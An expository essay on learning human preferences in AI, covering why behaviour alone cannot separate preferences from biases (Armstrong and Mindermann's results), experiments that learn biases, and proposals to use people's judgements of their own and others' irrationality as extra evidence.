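# Learning human preferences from people's judgements of their own and others' irrationality

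## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

Preference learning is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what people want so that machines can act on it. Most of its evidence is behaviour, such as what people buy, click on, say and choose. But people misjudge odds, give in to temptation and start things too late, and a system that treats every action as evidence of preference will learn these mistakes as preferences. People often recognise such mistakes in themselves ("I should not have bought that") and in others ("she only clicked because of the headline"). A rationality judgement is a statement that a choice did or did not serve someone's preferences, and such judgements could be a second kind of evidence. The case for needing a second kind rests on the result that no amount of behaviour alone settles what a person wants.

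Suppose someone always picks cake over fruit. She may want cake and choose accordingly, want fruit but always choose the option she wants less, or want neither and pick cake out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her choose cannot show which is true. The difference still matters to anyone buying food for her.

### Policies, planners and rewards

Researchers use the term "policy" for a description of what a person would do in every situation. A reward function represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a numerical value. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the person's reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function together form a planner-reward pair, which is one possible explanation of a policy. The pair is compatible with the policy if the planner produces exactly that policy from that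 reward function. At least three pairs are compatible with the cake eater's policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give artificial agents an objective. They knew that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and they chose among them with a margin rule, which requires the demonstrator's total reward to exceed that of every alternative policy by a set amount.

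The margin rule assumes that the demonstrator chooses well. Most later work makes a weaker assumption, called noisy rationality, that people usually choose the better option but make random mistakes, less often when the mistake is worse. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliable the person is. If a person values cake 1 more than fruit, she takes cake about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% when β is 3. When β is 0, she picks at random.

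Under noisy rationality, if the cake eater always takes cake, she wants cake, probably a lot. Her lunches alone don't establish this. The conclusion depends on the assumption that her errors are random, and it fails when she keeps making the same error. Random errors average out over many observations, but a bias, meaning a systematic departure of someone's choices from what would serve her preferences, does not. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Perhaps he underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or perhaps he overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows graduate students would choose the first explanation, but noisy rationality gives no grounds for preferring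 it.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer knows the environment completely, including the probability of each action's possible outcomes. The observer also knows the person's whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add no information. Only the planner and the reward function are unknown.

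Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. With that planner, the same behaviour is compatible with loving cake, hating cake or wanting to be struck by lightning. They call the proof trivial, but the consequence for an assistant is severe. A policy's value loss is the gap between what it achieves and the best achievable. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its value loss is at least half of the worst possible. Without an assumption about the planner, observation cannot rule that reward function out, so the assistant cannot guarantee a smaller loss by hedging.

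Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning were used to milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers, so that ambiguity is harmless. And if a perfectly rational person's behaviour in one environment is consistent with several reward functions, observing her in enough other environments can narrow them down. When her rationality is also unknown, the ambiguity is no longer harmless, and observing her in more environments does not resolve it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error for systems that learn from a person's recorded history. If two possible worlds generate exactly the same record but the person prefers a different action in each, a procedure that uses only the record must behave the same way in both, so its chances of being right in the two add up to at most one. It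 is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, and a longer record of the same kind does not help.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Theorems of this "anything fits" type are common in machine learning, and they seldom worry anyone, because there is a standard cure: prefer the simplest explanation that fits. A planner that ignores its input and happens to output someone's entire life looks like a cheat, and one might expect a cheat on that scale to be complicated. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that it isn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of the thing in question, and they exhibit three pairs that are absurd and simple:

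- The indifferent pair. The planner outputs the observed policy regardless, and the reward function is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.
- The greedy pair. The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. She wants every single thing she does, missed trains included.
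- The anti-greedy pair. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does. Her whole life is the thing she least wants.

The three absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy, because each can be built from it with a short instruction, such as "output this whatever the input" or "give 1 to whatever this policy does". No compatible pair, including the one that sensible people would accept, can be much simpler than the policy, because a short instruction to run the pair's planner on its reward function yields the policy. Each absurd pair is therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair in complexity, so a learner that prefers short explanations has no reason to avoid it.

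A second problem, in some ways worse than the first, is that opposite preferences can explain the same behaviour. For any planner p, define its negative −p as the planner that flips the sign of a reward function before acting on it. If −p receives the flipped reward function −R, the two flips cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). Hence if the pair (p, R) explains a person's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which she wants the reverse of everything and is bad at getting it in exactly the way needed to produce the same actions. The second explanation adds only two minus signs. If a learner halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit of program, those signs shift the odds by a modest fixed factor. Since both explanations predict the same actions, no later observation can shift the odds further.

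Ruling out perverse planners does not solve the problem, because opposite reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when both planners are sane. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only four tens would beat, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is very unlikely to hold the tens, or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his manner that he does hold them. In that hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Seeing how Alice reached her decision would distinguish them. In practice, so would watching her on other evenings, but interpreting what she does then already requires many assumptions about how people work.

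### What is proved and what is only argued

The three absurd pairs and the mirror image are all provably compatible with the person's behaviour. The claims about simplicity are also provable, but they depend on the programming language. In a language that named the true pair "0" and needed a very long description for every other pair, the true pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, which can express operations like flipping a sign or taking a maximum in few symbols. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the languages people use can all do this.

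Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would accept is substantially more complex than the absurd ones. They say this is hard to prove because formally defining "acceptable" would come close to solving the original problem. One of their arguments is that an acceptable explanation must specify how large each bias is, in whom and when, not just mention that people have biases. In experiments on anchoring, where an irrelevant number such as the end of a social security number shifts what people will pay, the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable explanation has to contain that fact and many others like it. The absurd explanations contain none of them, because in them the person is always perfectly successful or always perfectly wrong. Another argument is that people's judgements of rationality vary with culture, with the individual and even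 with the order of the questions, so choosing one acceptable explanation adds information that is not in the policy. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one, which is weak evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann more or less concede.

A preference for simplicity does not single out the acceptable explanation, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, the preference actively favours the absurd explanations. If it is false, the acceptable explanation is close to the minimum complexity, but so are the absurd ones. The mirror image is a problem in both cases.

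One objection is that program length is the wrong measure of complexity. It ignores running time, for instance, and the greedy pair is slow because it must consult the entire policy once for every available action to find the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent pair does not have this problem, and that a planner able to read its reward function's code can avoid the repeated consultation. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not work, because the greedy pair has a minimal planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but would allow hybrids that are indifferent in some situations and greedy in others. The result is less certain for the penalties that machine-learning engineers use. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of an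 earlier essay by Armstrong, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggestive for other ways of favouring simple models.

### Christiano's version of the problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). His "easy" problem assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought even this problem was wide open.

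Christiano argued that a system can match a human expert at a task by imitating her, but to do better it must know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Only a model of her mistakes can supply that, so he called the error model "the main affair". Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this doesn't help them build an error model, because a perfectly accurate prediction of a person's behaviour includes her mistakes. Christiano allowed that simple error models do well in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another, but he did not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

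He also worried that there may be no fact about what a person wants, a possibility the formal result does not address. The most principled account of what the human brain optimises for is probably reproductive success, which is not what anybody means by their values. Cognitive science might show only that the question was badly posed. Armstrong's essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, gives the example of a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch might be coercive brain surgery, release from tiresome obligations, or a change in what the machine enjoys, and the machine's complete program is consistent with all three. One reader objected that the machine has no values, just as a retractable pen has none. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially the ones people have examined least, behave rather like the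 machine. That seems a fair description of some preferences, but it is a poor description of the student's wish to meet his deadline, and preferences of that sort are enough to make the inference problem worth solving.

### Learning the biases along with the preferences

Shah and colleagues tested how few assumptions are enough to infer what a person wants. They trained a neural network to stand in for the person's planner, so that they could learn her biases from data instead of listing them in advance. All their methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because the mirror image also plans consistently, so they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal, so training starts from a network that imitates a perfect planner and then adjusts the planner and rewards together. The second is that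 the researchers know what the person wanted in some of the tasks. They learn her planner from those tasks and use it to infer her rewards in the rest.

The twelve people were simulated, and they moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. They comprised six types of planner and a noisy version of each: a perfect planner, two who discounted the future too steeply, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum.

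| How the method models the person | Score, average of all twelve | Score, perfect planner | Moves predicted on new grids, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
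| Network, learns with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner beat assuming one, on average, which is the encouraging part. The discouraging part is the price of using a network at all. For the perfect planner, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the networks at best 88.5%, so imprecise planning cost about as much as adapting to biases gained. (The exact calculation has its own weakness. When the simulated person was noisy but otherwise unbiased, its score fell to 8.7%.)

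In the fifth row, the network had neither extra assumption. It predicted the person's moves on new grids better than any other method in the comparison, but the reward function it found was the least accurate and nearly worthless. The exact calculation predicted worst and recovered the reward function best. Several moves are often equally good on these grids, which lowers all the prediction figures, but the results still illustrate Christiano's point that a method can predict a person's behaviour well without recovering what she wants.

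These experiments all used toy worlds and simulated people. The second assumption also shifts the difficulty to the training tasks, where someone has to know what the person wanted. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach further by dropping the model of the planner and learning to infer rewards directly from behaviour. It too relies on training tasks where the rewards are known or people can label them.

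However, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can reveal more about her reward function than a rational one, provided the observer has the right model of her irrationality. A perfectly rational person who prefers cake to fruit takes cake every day, whether her preference is slight or strong. A person who chooses noisily sometimes takes fruit by mistake, and does so more often when she barely cares, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strong her preference is. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever one she had, so watching her gave almost no information about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour revealed about half of the information there was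 to learn about her reward function.

In the same simulations, when the person had a systematic bias and the observer assumed noisy rationality, the inference could be so bad that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was, in many cases, still much better than assuming noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues explain that they used no human subjects because an experimenter can check an inferred reward function only by already knowing the real one, which for real people is what the experimenter is trying to infer.

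### How far a wrong model distorts the answer

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, and even small errors can matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), covers the three standard models, which are perfect rationality, noisy rationality and a model closely related to noisy rationality. Noisy rationality tolerates several kinds of error, but none of the three models tolerates even a slight error about the discount factor (how much less the person cares about later rewards) or about the effects of the person's actions.

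The reason is easiest to see for the discount factor. Suppose we add to someone's reward function a bonus for arriving somewhere and a matching penalty for leaving, adjusted for the delay. The two cancel over a whole plan, so her behaviour stays the same. An observer with a slightly wrong discount factor gets the adjustment slightly wrong, so for him the two don't fully cancel. Because the bonus can be arbitrarily large relative to everything else, the remainder can outweigh her real preferences. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions, the one he infers can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to hers, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

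This probably does not contradict the finding that a roughly right model often suffices. Skalse and Abate's proof concerns the worst case over all reward functions. The random environments of Chan and colleagues allowed only 64 candidates, each a simple assignment of values to three states, and these mostly did not include the reward functions that cause the worst-case errors. The practical risk therefore depends on how many of the things people might want can be ruled out in advance, which is another assumption that behaviour does not supply.

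*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging theorem. If a reward function close to the demonstrator's true one explains her behaviour in all the environments considered, then the learned reward function leads to about as good results in new environments as the demonstrator herself would get. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal or noisier than the learner supposes. But the condition in effect requires that her errors be small and look like slightly different wants, and a strong bias may not meet it. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only of performance close to the demonstrator's, which is the limit Christiano described.

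When people are still finding out what they like, what an observer can learn from their choices also depends on what it assumes about their errors. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who samples many genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her average value loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for her, essentially by copying her latest choice, but they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her reward function. If the observer also assumes that she becomes noisily rational about her true rewards, it can infer the values of all the options from how often she chooses each one.

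Some errors are also easily mistaken for preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies simulated drivers who have limited attention and may fail to account for a patch of ice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers see everything. To give it a fair chance of fitting these drivers, the researchers let it add a reward for driving over ice. With that reward, the method can fit the driving quite well even though it represents inattention as a liking for ice.

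The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the chatbot to score well on it. The fitting step normally assumes noisy rationality with a single fixed β for everyone and every question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with simulated annotators and questions designed to trigger known biases. Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. When the annotators preferred the biased answer as often as the correct one, ordinary training left the model at 47.9%. When they preferred the biased answer three times out of four, it fell to 1.8%. Evenly split errors cancel out, as noisy rationality predicts, but a consistent majority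 of errors looks like a preference, and the model learned it as one. Setting β to other fixed values made no real difference.

Horter and colleagues did improve the results by adding information from outside the choices. They used a second language model to estimate how likely each chosen answer was to reflect a bias, and gave suspect choices less weight. With the same lopsided annotations, the trained model then answered correctly 67.6% of the time. The gain depended on how well the second model detected each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases it detected more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for those it detected at close to chance.

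## What a judgement about rationality adds to behaviour

Horter and colleagues improved their chatbot by using an estimate of which of the annotators' choices were mistakes, information that the choices themselves did not contain. Any method that learns what people want from imperfect behaviour needs an estimate like this, and has to get it from a source other than the behaviour.

### Normative assumptions

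Armstrong calls an assumption that fills this gap "normative" because it concerns what counts as choosing well or badly. In *Normative assumptions*, his essay on regret, he defines it as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs, (p, R) and (p′, R′), that produce the same policy, p(R) = p′(R′).

Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies its odds between two explanations by how much better one of them predicted each new observation. Two pairs with the same policy, such as a pair and its mirror image, predict every action equally well, so the multiplier is always 1 and the odds never change.

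The assumption can change the starting odds, say to 99 to 1 in favour of people wanting roughly what they pursue, or it can add an update that Bayes' rule would not make. With the second method, when she says "I shouldn't have had that", the observer first adjusts the odds for how probable each explanation made the sentence, then multiplies them again, say by 9, in favour of explanations under which the sentence is true. Armstrong regards the two methods as equivalent, but a computer can sometimes carry out only one of them.

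Noisy rationality is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners, P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p), where π is the policy. It has no value until someone decides how likely each planner is. Noisy rationality makes that decision once, for everybody. A rationality judgement gives information about the planner in a particular case, which sets it apart from other things a system might learn from:

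- A demonstration is behaviour that an observer treats as a sign of preference. She takes the cake at lunch.
- A stated preference is a report of what someone wants. "I like fruit better than cake."
- A rating scores an outcome. She gives the cake four stars out of five.
- A rationality judgement says whether a choice served a preference. "I only took the cake because it was next to the till." If she says this about herself it is a self-assessment, and if a colleague says it about her it is a third-party assessment.
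- A meta-preference is a preference about one's preferences, or about how to settle conflicts among them. "When my cravings and my plans conflict, go by my plans."

Demonstrations, stated preferences and ratings are evidence about the reward function, provided the observer knows how far to trust them. The observer can use the remark about the till to decide how far to trust the choice of lunch as evidence. Ordinary speech can report a preference and a mistake together, as in "I should have had the fruit". Regret about an action also differs from regret about an outcome. Someone who says "I knew it was wrong when I booked it" admits to choosing badly, whereas someone who says that rain ruined her holiday regrets only the outcome. In a 2017 companion essay with the same main title, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong observes that regret about actions helps people to model themselves as partly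 irrational.

### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong's worked example uses a verdict on an outcome, which keeps the algebra short. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Suppose she always says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the iPhone. Four numbers describe what she might want:

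- α is how much more she values the sword than the iPhone, and is negative if she prefers the iPhone.
- β is how much she values saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" when she has the sword.
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" when she has the iPhone.

At this stage her sentences count only as actions, which she may like or dislike performing. Armstrong allows two planners, a fully rational one and a fully anti-rational one that always takes the option she wants less.

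When she has the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more to her than saying "unhappy". When she has the iPhone, it is worth β + δ more. Given her behaviour, β + γ must be at least zero and β + δ at most zero if she is rational, and the reverse if she is anti-rational. α appears in neither condition because she did not choose the gift. Ignoring ties, four explanations fit her behaviour, since she could be rational or anti-rational and could have wanted either gift.

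| Gift she wants | What she wants to do when she speaks | Planner | Fits what she says | Still fits if her stated regret is true | Still fits if she also tries to get the sword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Tell the truth | Rational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sword | Lie | Anti-rational | Yes | Yes | No |
| iPhone | Lie | Rational | Yes | No | No |
| iPhone | Tell the truth | Anti-rational | Yes | No | No |

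Adding the normative assumption that her expressions of regret are true makes α at least zero and rules out both explanations on which she wants the iPhone. She could still be an anti-rational person who wants the sword. In that case she also wants to lie about it, but she always fails and tells the truth. The assumption leaves this explanation open because it concerns only the gift and doesn't constrain the planner.

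With the normative assumption in place, the observer can learn more from further behaviour. Suppose she can raise or lower her chance of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and later says she is happy with it, the observer can rule out the bungling liar, because an anti-rational person who wanted the sword would have avoided it. If she avoids the sword and then says she is happy with it, the observer can conclude that she is anti-rational. Without the normative assumption, an observer who saw her go after the sword could not tell whether she was rational and wanted the sword or anti-rational and wanted the iPhone.

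She might still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about speaking. That mixed planner fits all the evidence, and its only drawback is that it takes longer to describe than a fully rational one. A preference for simplicity could not help the observer choose between mirror images, but it helps here, especially if the observer repeats the experiment with many variations.

Armstrong does not accept the assumption as it stands. She may be insincere, for example if she is talking to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed her the present. The observer then needs a description of when stated regret is sincere, and if that description is complicated, the observer again cannot tell real preferences from complicated biases and noise. He thinks the assumption that stated regret is often correct is still somewhat useful, though a system that relied on it alone might learn only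 to minimise regret.

### The argument from agreement

In the gift example, one trusted statement breaks a tie that behaviour cannot. A more general argument says that people's everyday judgements contain the assumptions a machine lacks:

1. Behaviour alone cannot separate planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy.
2. People separate them anyway, whenever they call one act a choice and another a slip.
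3. Different people mostly separate them in the same way.
4. Behaviour did not supply this agreement, so it must rest on assumptions that people share.
5. A machine that receives the judgements can borrow the assumptions, without anyone having to write them down.

Much of this argument comes from the conclusion of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, where they note that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Critics dispute each step of the argument.

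Newer work supports the claim about behaviour and also shows a limit to it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and a system that sees only her choices. Suppose she mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then seems to her to work 70% of the time, and she treats it exactly as an unbiased user would treat one that really works 70% of the time. The paper proves that no method can do better than chance at telling which of the two users it is watching.

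Confirmation bias is different, because the user discounts failures more heavily the more she already believes in the option. If the system can make a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will keep choosing it. Intervening can therefore sometimes reveal more than observation alone, though it is an open question whether a system could detect this bias without intervening. But the test works only because Biechy and colleagues assume that both users want successes. A user who liked the failing option for its own sake would also keep choosing it, and ruling out that explanation requires a normative assumption.

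Looking inside the person might also distinguish the pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, their poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone reading the programs will say that Alice wants money in the first and wants to lose to Bob in the second. Both readings depend on the variables meaning what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such labels.

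In his 2018 essay *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah found it perplexing that people seem to tell rational from anti-rational behaviour so easily. A reader doubted that they do. Given two business owners, one pursuing profit and the other pursuing losses but failing perfectly, the reader would not expect to know which was which, and suspected that there was no relevant difference. Shah replied that he would disbelieve the story about the second owner, because he has a strong prior that people pursue what they want. Shah thereby concedes that people assume which behaviour is rational rather than observe it, but that assumption is enough for the argument.

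The fact that people predict one another successfully does not show that they have found the right pair either, because its mirror image makes the same predictions. If the cake eater confirms that her colleague has read her correctly, that is one more judgement.

The evidence is mixed on how far people agree about what is irrational, but the argument needs agreement only on a large class of clear cases. Most people would accept, for example, that drunk people choose worse than sober ones. Anchoring is another example, and Armstrong had yet to hear anyone argue that people really value paying prices close to random numbers they have just heard.

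In his companion essay, Armstrong asks what people assume when they agree about this. He considers a hypothetical version in which the seller insults some customers and compliments others, and he would bet that the complimented customers pay more. In another version, the customers also know that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world. Something other than the product changes the price in every version. Yet he would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what does not matter.

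That theory cannot come from logic alone. The usual way to prove that a pattern of choices is irrational is to show that a trader could exploit it to drain the person's money. But one of Armstrong's readers pointed out that someone who enjoyed making those trades would be paying for a pleasure. Ruling this out requires a view about what sorts of things people enjoy.

The inference that people share assumptions is sound, but it doesn't show where those assumptions come from. People may be born with them, or learn them as children from adults who point out their mistakes. A reader of Shah's essay suggested that people simulate one another on very similar brains, citing as evidence that people have more trouble inferring the goals of those whose brains work unusually. Any of these would lead people to agree, but they would also agree if they shared a blind spot, so agreement doesn't guarantee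 that the assumptions are correct.

The remaining claim is that a machine can take the assumptions from people. This is appealing because people can make these judgements without being able to say how. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the ability to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to program. Examples should therefore be easier to supply than rules. Engineers already depend on this ability. A team building a clickbait detector collects headlines that people click on but would not really want to read, and adjusts the system until its output looks right. The clicks do not identify those headlines, so the team has to use its own judgement.

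One difficulty is that a judgement is also behaviour, so the machine needs some reason to treat it as true. Another is that people's assumptions work best in ordinary human situations. They may give poor answers, or none, about people who have altered their own minds or about circumstances that nobody has faced.

### What a learner gains from judgements

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong restate the gap in terms of information in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022). For an observer who is uncertain about the planner, the reward function and the policy, the first two together have more entropy than the policy, H(R, p) > H(π), so learning the policy leaves some uncertainty about them. Gorman and Armstrong also posit that anyone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward function. This fails for the indifferent planner, which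 ignores the reward function. But for planners that respond to what a person wants, learning how she errs narrows down what she wants.

The most basic thing a judgement about rationality adds is the sign of a preference, meaning whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. Someone who takes the cake may want it and be choosing rationally, or may want to avoid it and be choosing perversely. Both explanations fit the person's behaviour, however much of it is observed, but one yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between them. "I'm glad I took the cake" provides that answer if the observer trusts the speaker. If the person might be rational about food but perverse about money, the observer needs a separate answer for each.

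A judgement can also specify the kind of mistake. If the student who missed his deadline says "I always think things will take half as long as they do", the observer can infer that he wanted to finish earlier. Chan and colleagues found in simulation that knowing the right type of bias often helps even when the observer misjudges its strength.

But people often misidentify the causes of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by inventing differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. A person's statement that a choice was a mistake may therefore deserve more trust than her account of why she made it. An outsider who knows about position effects may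 identify the cause better than she can.

Judgements can cover situations that the person has never faced. For example, "Don't let me sign anything when I'm angry" applies to contracts that nobody has drafted yet. A system that uses behaviour to predict what the person would want in such cases has to extrapolate from a reward function, which it cannot get from behaviour alone.

Finally, a learner can use judgements about rationality to give suspect choices less weight. This gain has the most direct experimental support, because Horter and colleagues tried it. They conclude that a learner does not need a perfect model of human thinking to benefit. But their judgements came from a language model, so the experiment tests the use of such judgements, not people's ability to make them.

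### Asking people or watching them

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made a broader case for asking people what they want. Irving and Askell consider a person's values, meaning their full set of detailed preferences, too complex for simple rules, but think people may still be able to judge particular cases. They therefore propose that developers ask people many questions about whether an action or outcome is better or worse, train a model on the answers, and train the AI system to do well according to that model. Data on what people do may be easier to get, but they argue it is often the wrong data. For example, companies train news feeds on clicks and likes instead of on what people would prefer after deliberation.

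In a 2018 talk, Askell said that some behaviour is too difficult for people to demonstrate, and some, such as the work of a large set of industrial robots, is too complex for them to approve or disapprove of as a whole. People can still answer small questions, such as whether it is better to save someone 20 minutes or 10. Each answer applies to more cases if the system also learns the reasons behind it. If it has learned roughly how much people like to eat at a meal, nobody needs to be asked whether they would prefer an omelette or a thousand hot dogs. Reducing the number of questions matters because Askell could not rule out that training would take tens of millions of short interactions.

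Irving and Askell did not expect the raw answers to be reliable, because people have biases, may lack the medical and legal knowledge to recognise malpractice, and cannot work out the best transit system in their heads. They want the answer a person would give if someone had pointed out her biases and she had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. To get closer to it, Irving and Askell suggest asking "Do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?" and having two AI systems find the arguments by debating in front of a human judge.

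They would mostly collect ratings and stated preferences. People would make judgements about rationality when they correct an answer. Askell imagines a person who learns that her decision showed a known bias, agrees that she does not want to be biased in that way, and gives a better answer next time. Askell adds that if people fall below some threshold of rationality and goodness, debate might amplify their worst tendencies instead.

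Irving and Askell quote Sugden's warning that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing the errors may not uncover a set of true preferences. Still, asking people has one clear advantage over watching them, because researchers can improve the answers by training the people who give them, choosing better questions and leaving out topics that people judge badly.

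In a recent experiment, AI agents predicted people's choices better from their past choices than from their written instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's 13 choices, and another received her instructions. Both then predicted her choices in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices, so people's own instructions did worse mainly because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. When people picked one of the two agents, they did not choose the better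 one significantly more often than chance.

The experiment is evidence against relying on people's own descriptions of what they want. It is weaker evidence against rationality judgements, because Ellis and Huang scored both agents against the person's later choices, including any mistakes. Six of the 13 pairs in each set tested for a well-known kind of inconsistency. For example, someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30, although the only change is that both chances have been divided by four. People who showed such patterns more often were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. A score based on choices cannot show whether they described their preferences badly or described them well and then failed to follow them.

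How informative people's statements are also depends on what is being predicted. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset that pairs people's stated preferences with their ratings of chatbot answers. People's requests about length tracked the weight they gave it, and the reasons they gave matched the qualities they perceived in the answers. But this kind of personal information only slightly improved predictions of how an individual would rank answers.

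### Definition or evidence

If a machine learns a reward function with the help of people's judgements, whether that function could still be wrong depends on what a normative assumption is.

In his essay on regret, Armstrong says that such assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function. No observation can favour one over another, so he does not see them as a way of getting closer to a true reward function that exists independently. People can ask whether an assumption gives a good definition by their own standards (for stated regret, his answer is "kinda"), but not whether it is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" (here, the reward function) from an "is" (behaviour) without an extra premise.

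A reader of the essay objected that it assumes moral anti-realism, and that a realist could give the same account. For a realist, there is a fact about what the cake eater wants, her behaviour does not determine it, and her judgements are fallible evidence of it. Induction is similar. We cannot deduce from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future will resemble the past, but we do not conclude that tomorrow's sunrise is a matter of definition. So a question may have an answer even if observation cannot settle it. An anti-realist can reply that the prediction about the sun can be checked the next morning, whereas no later observation tests a normative assumption.

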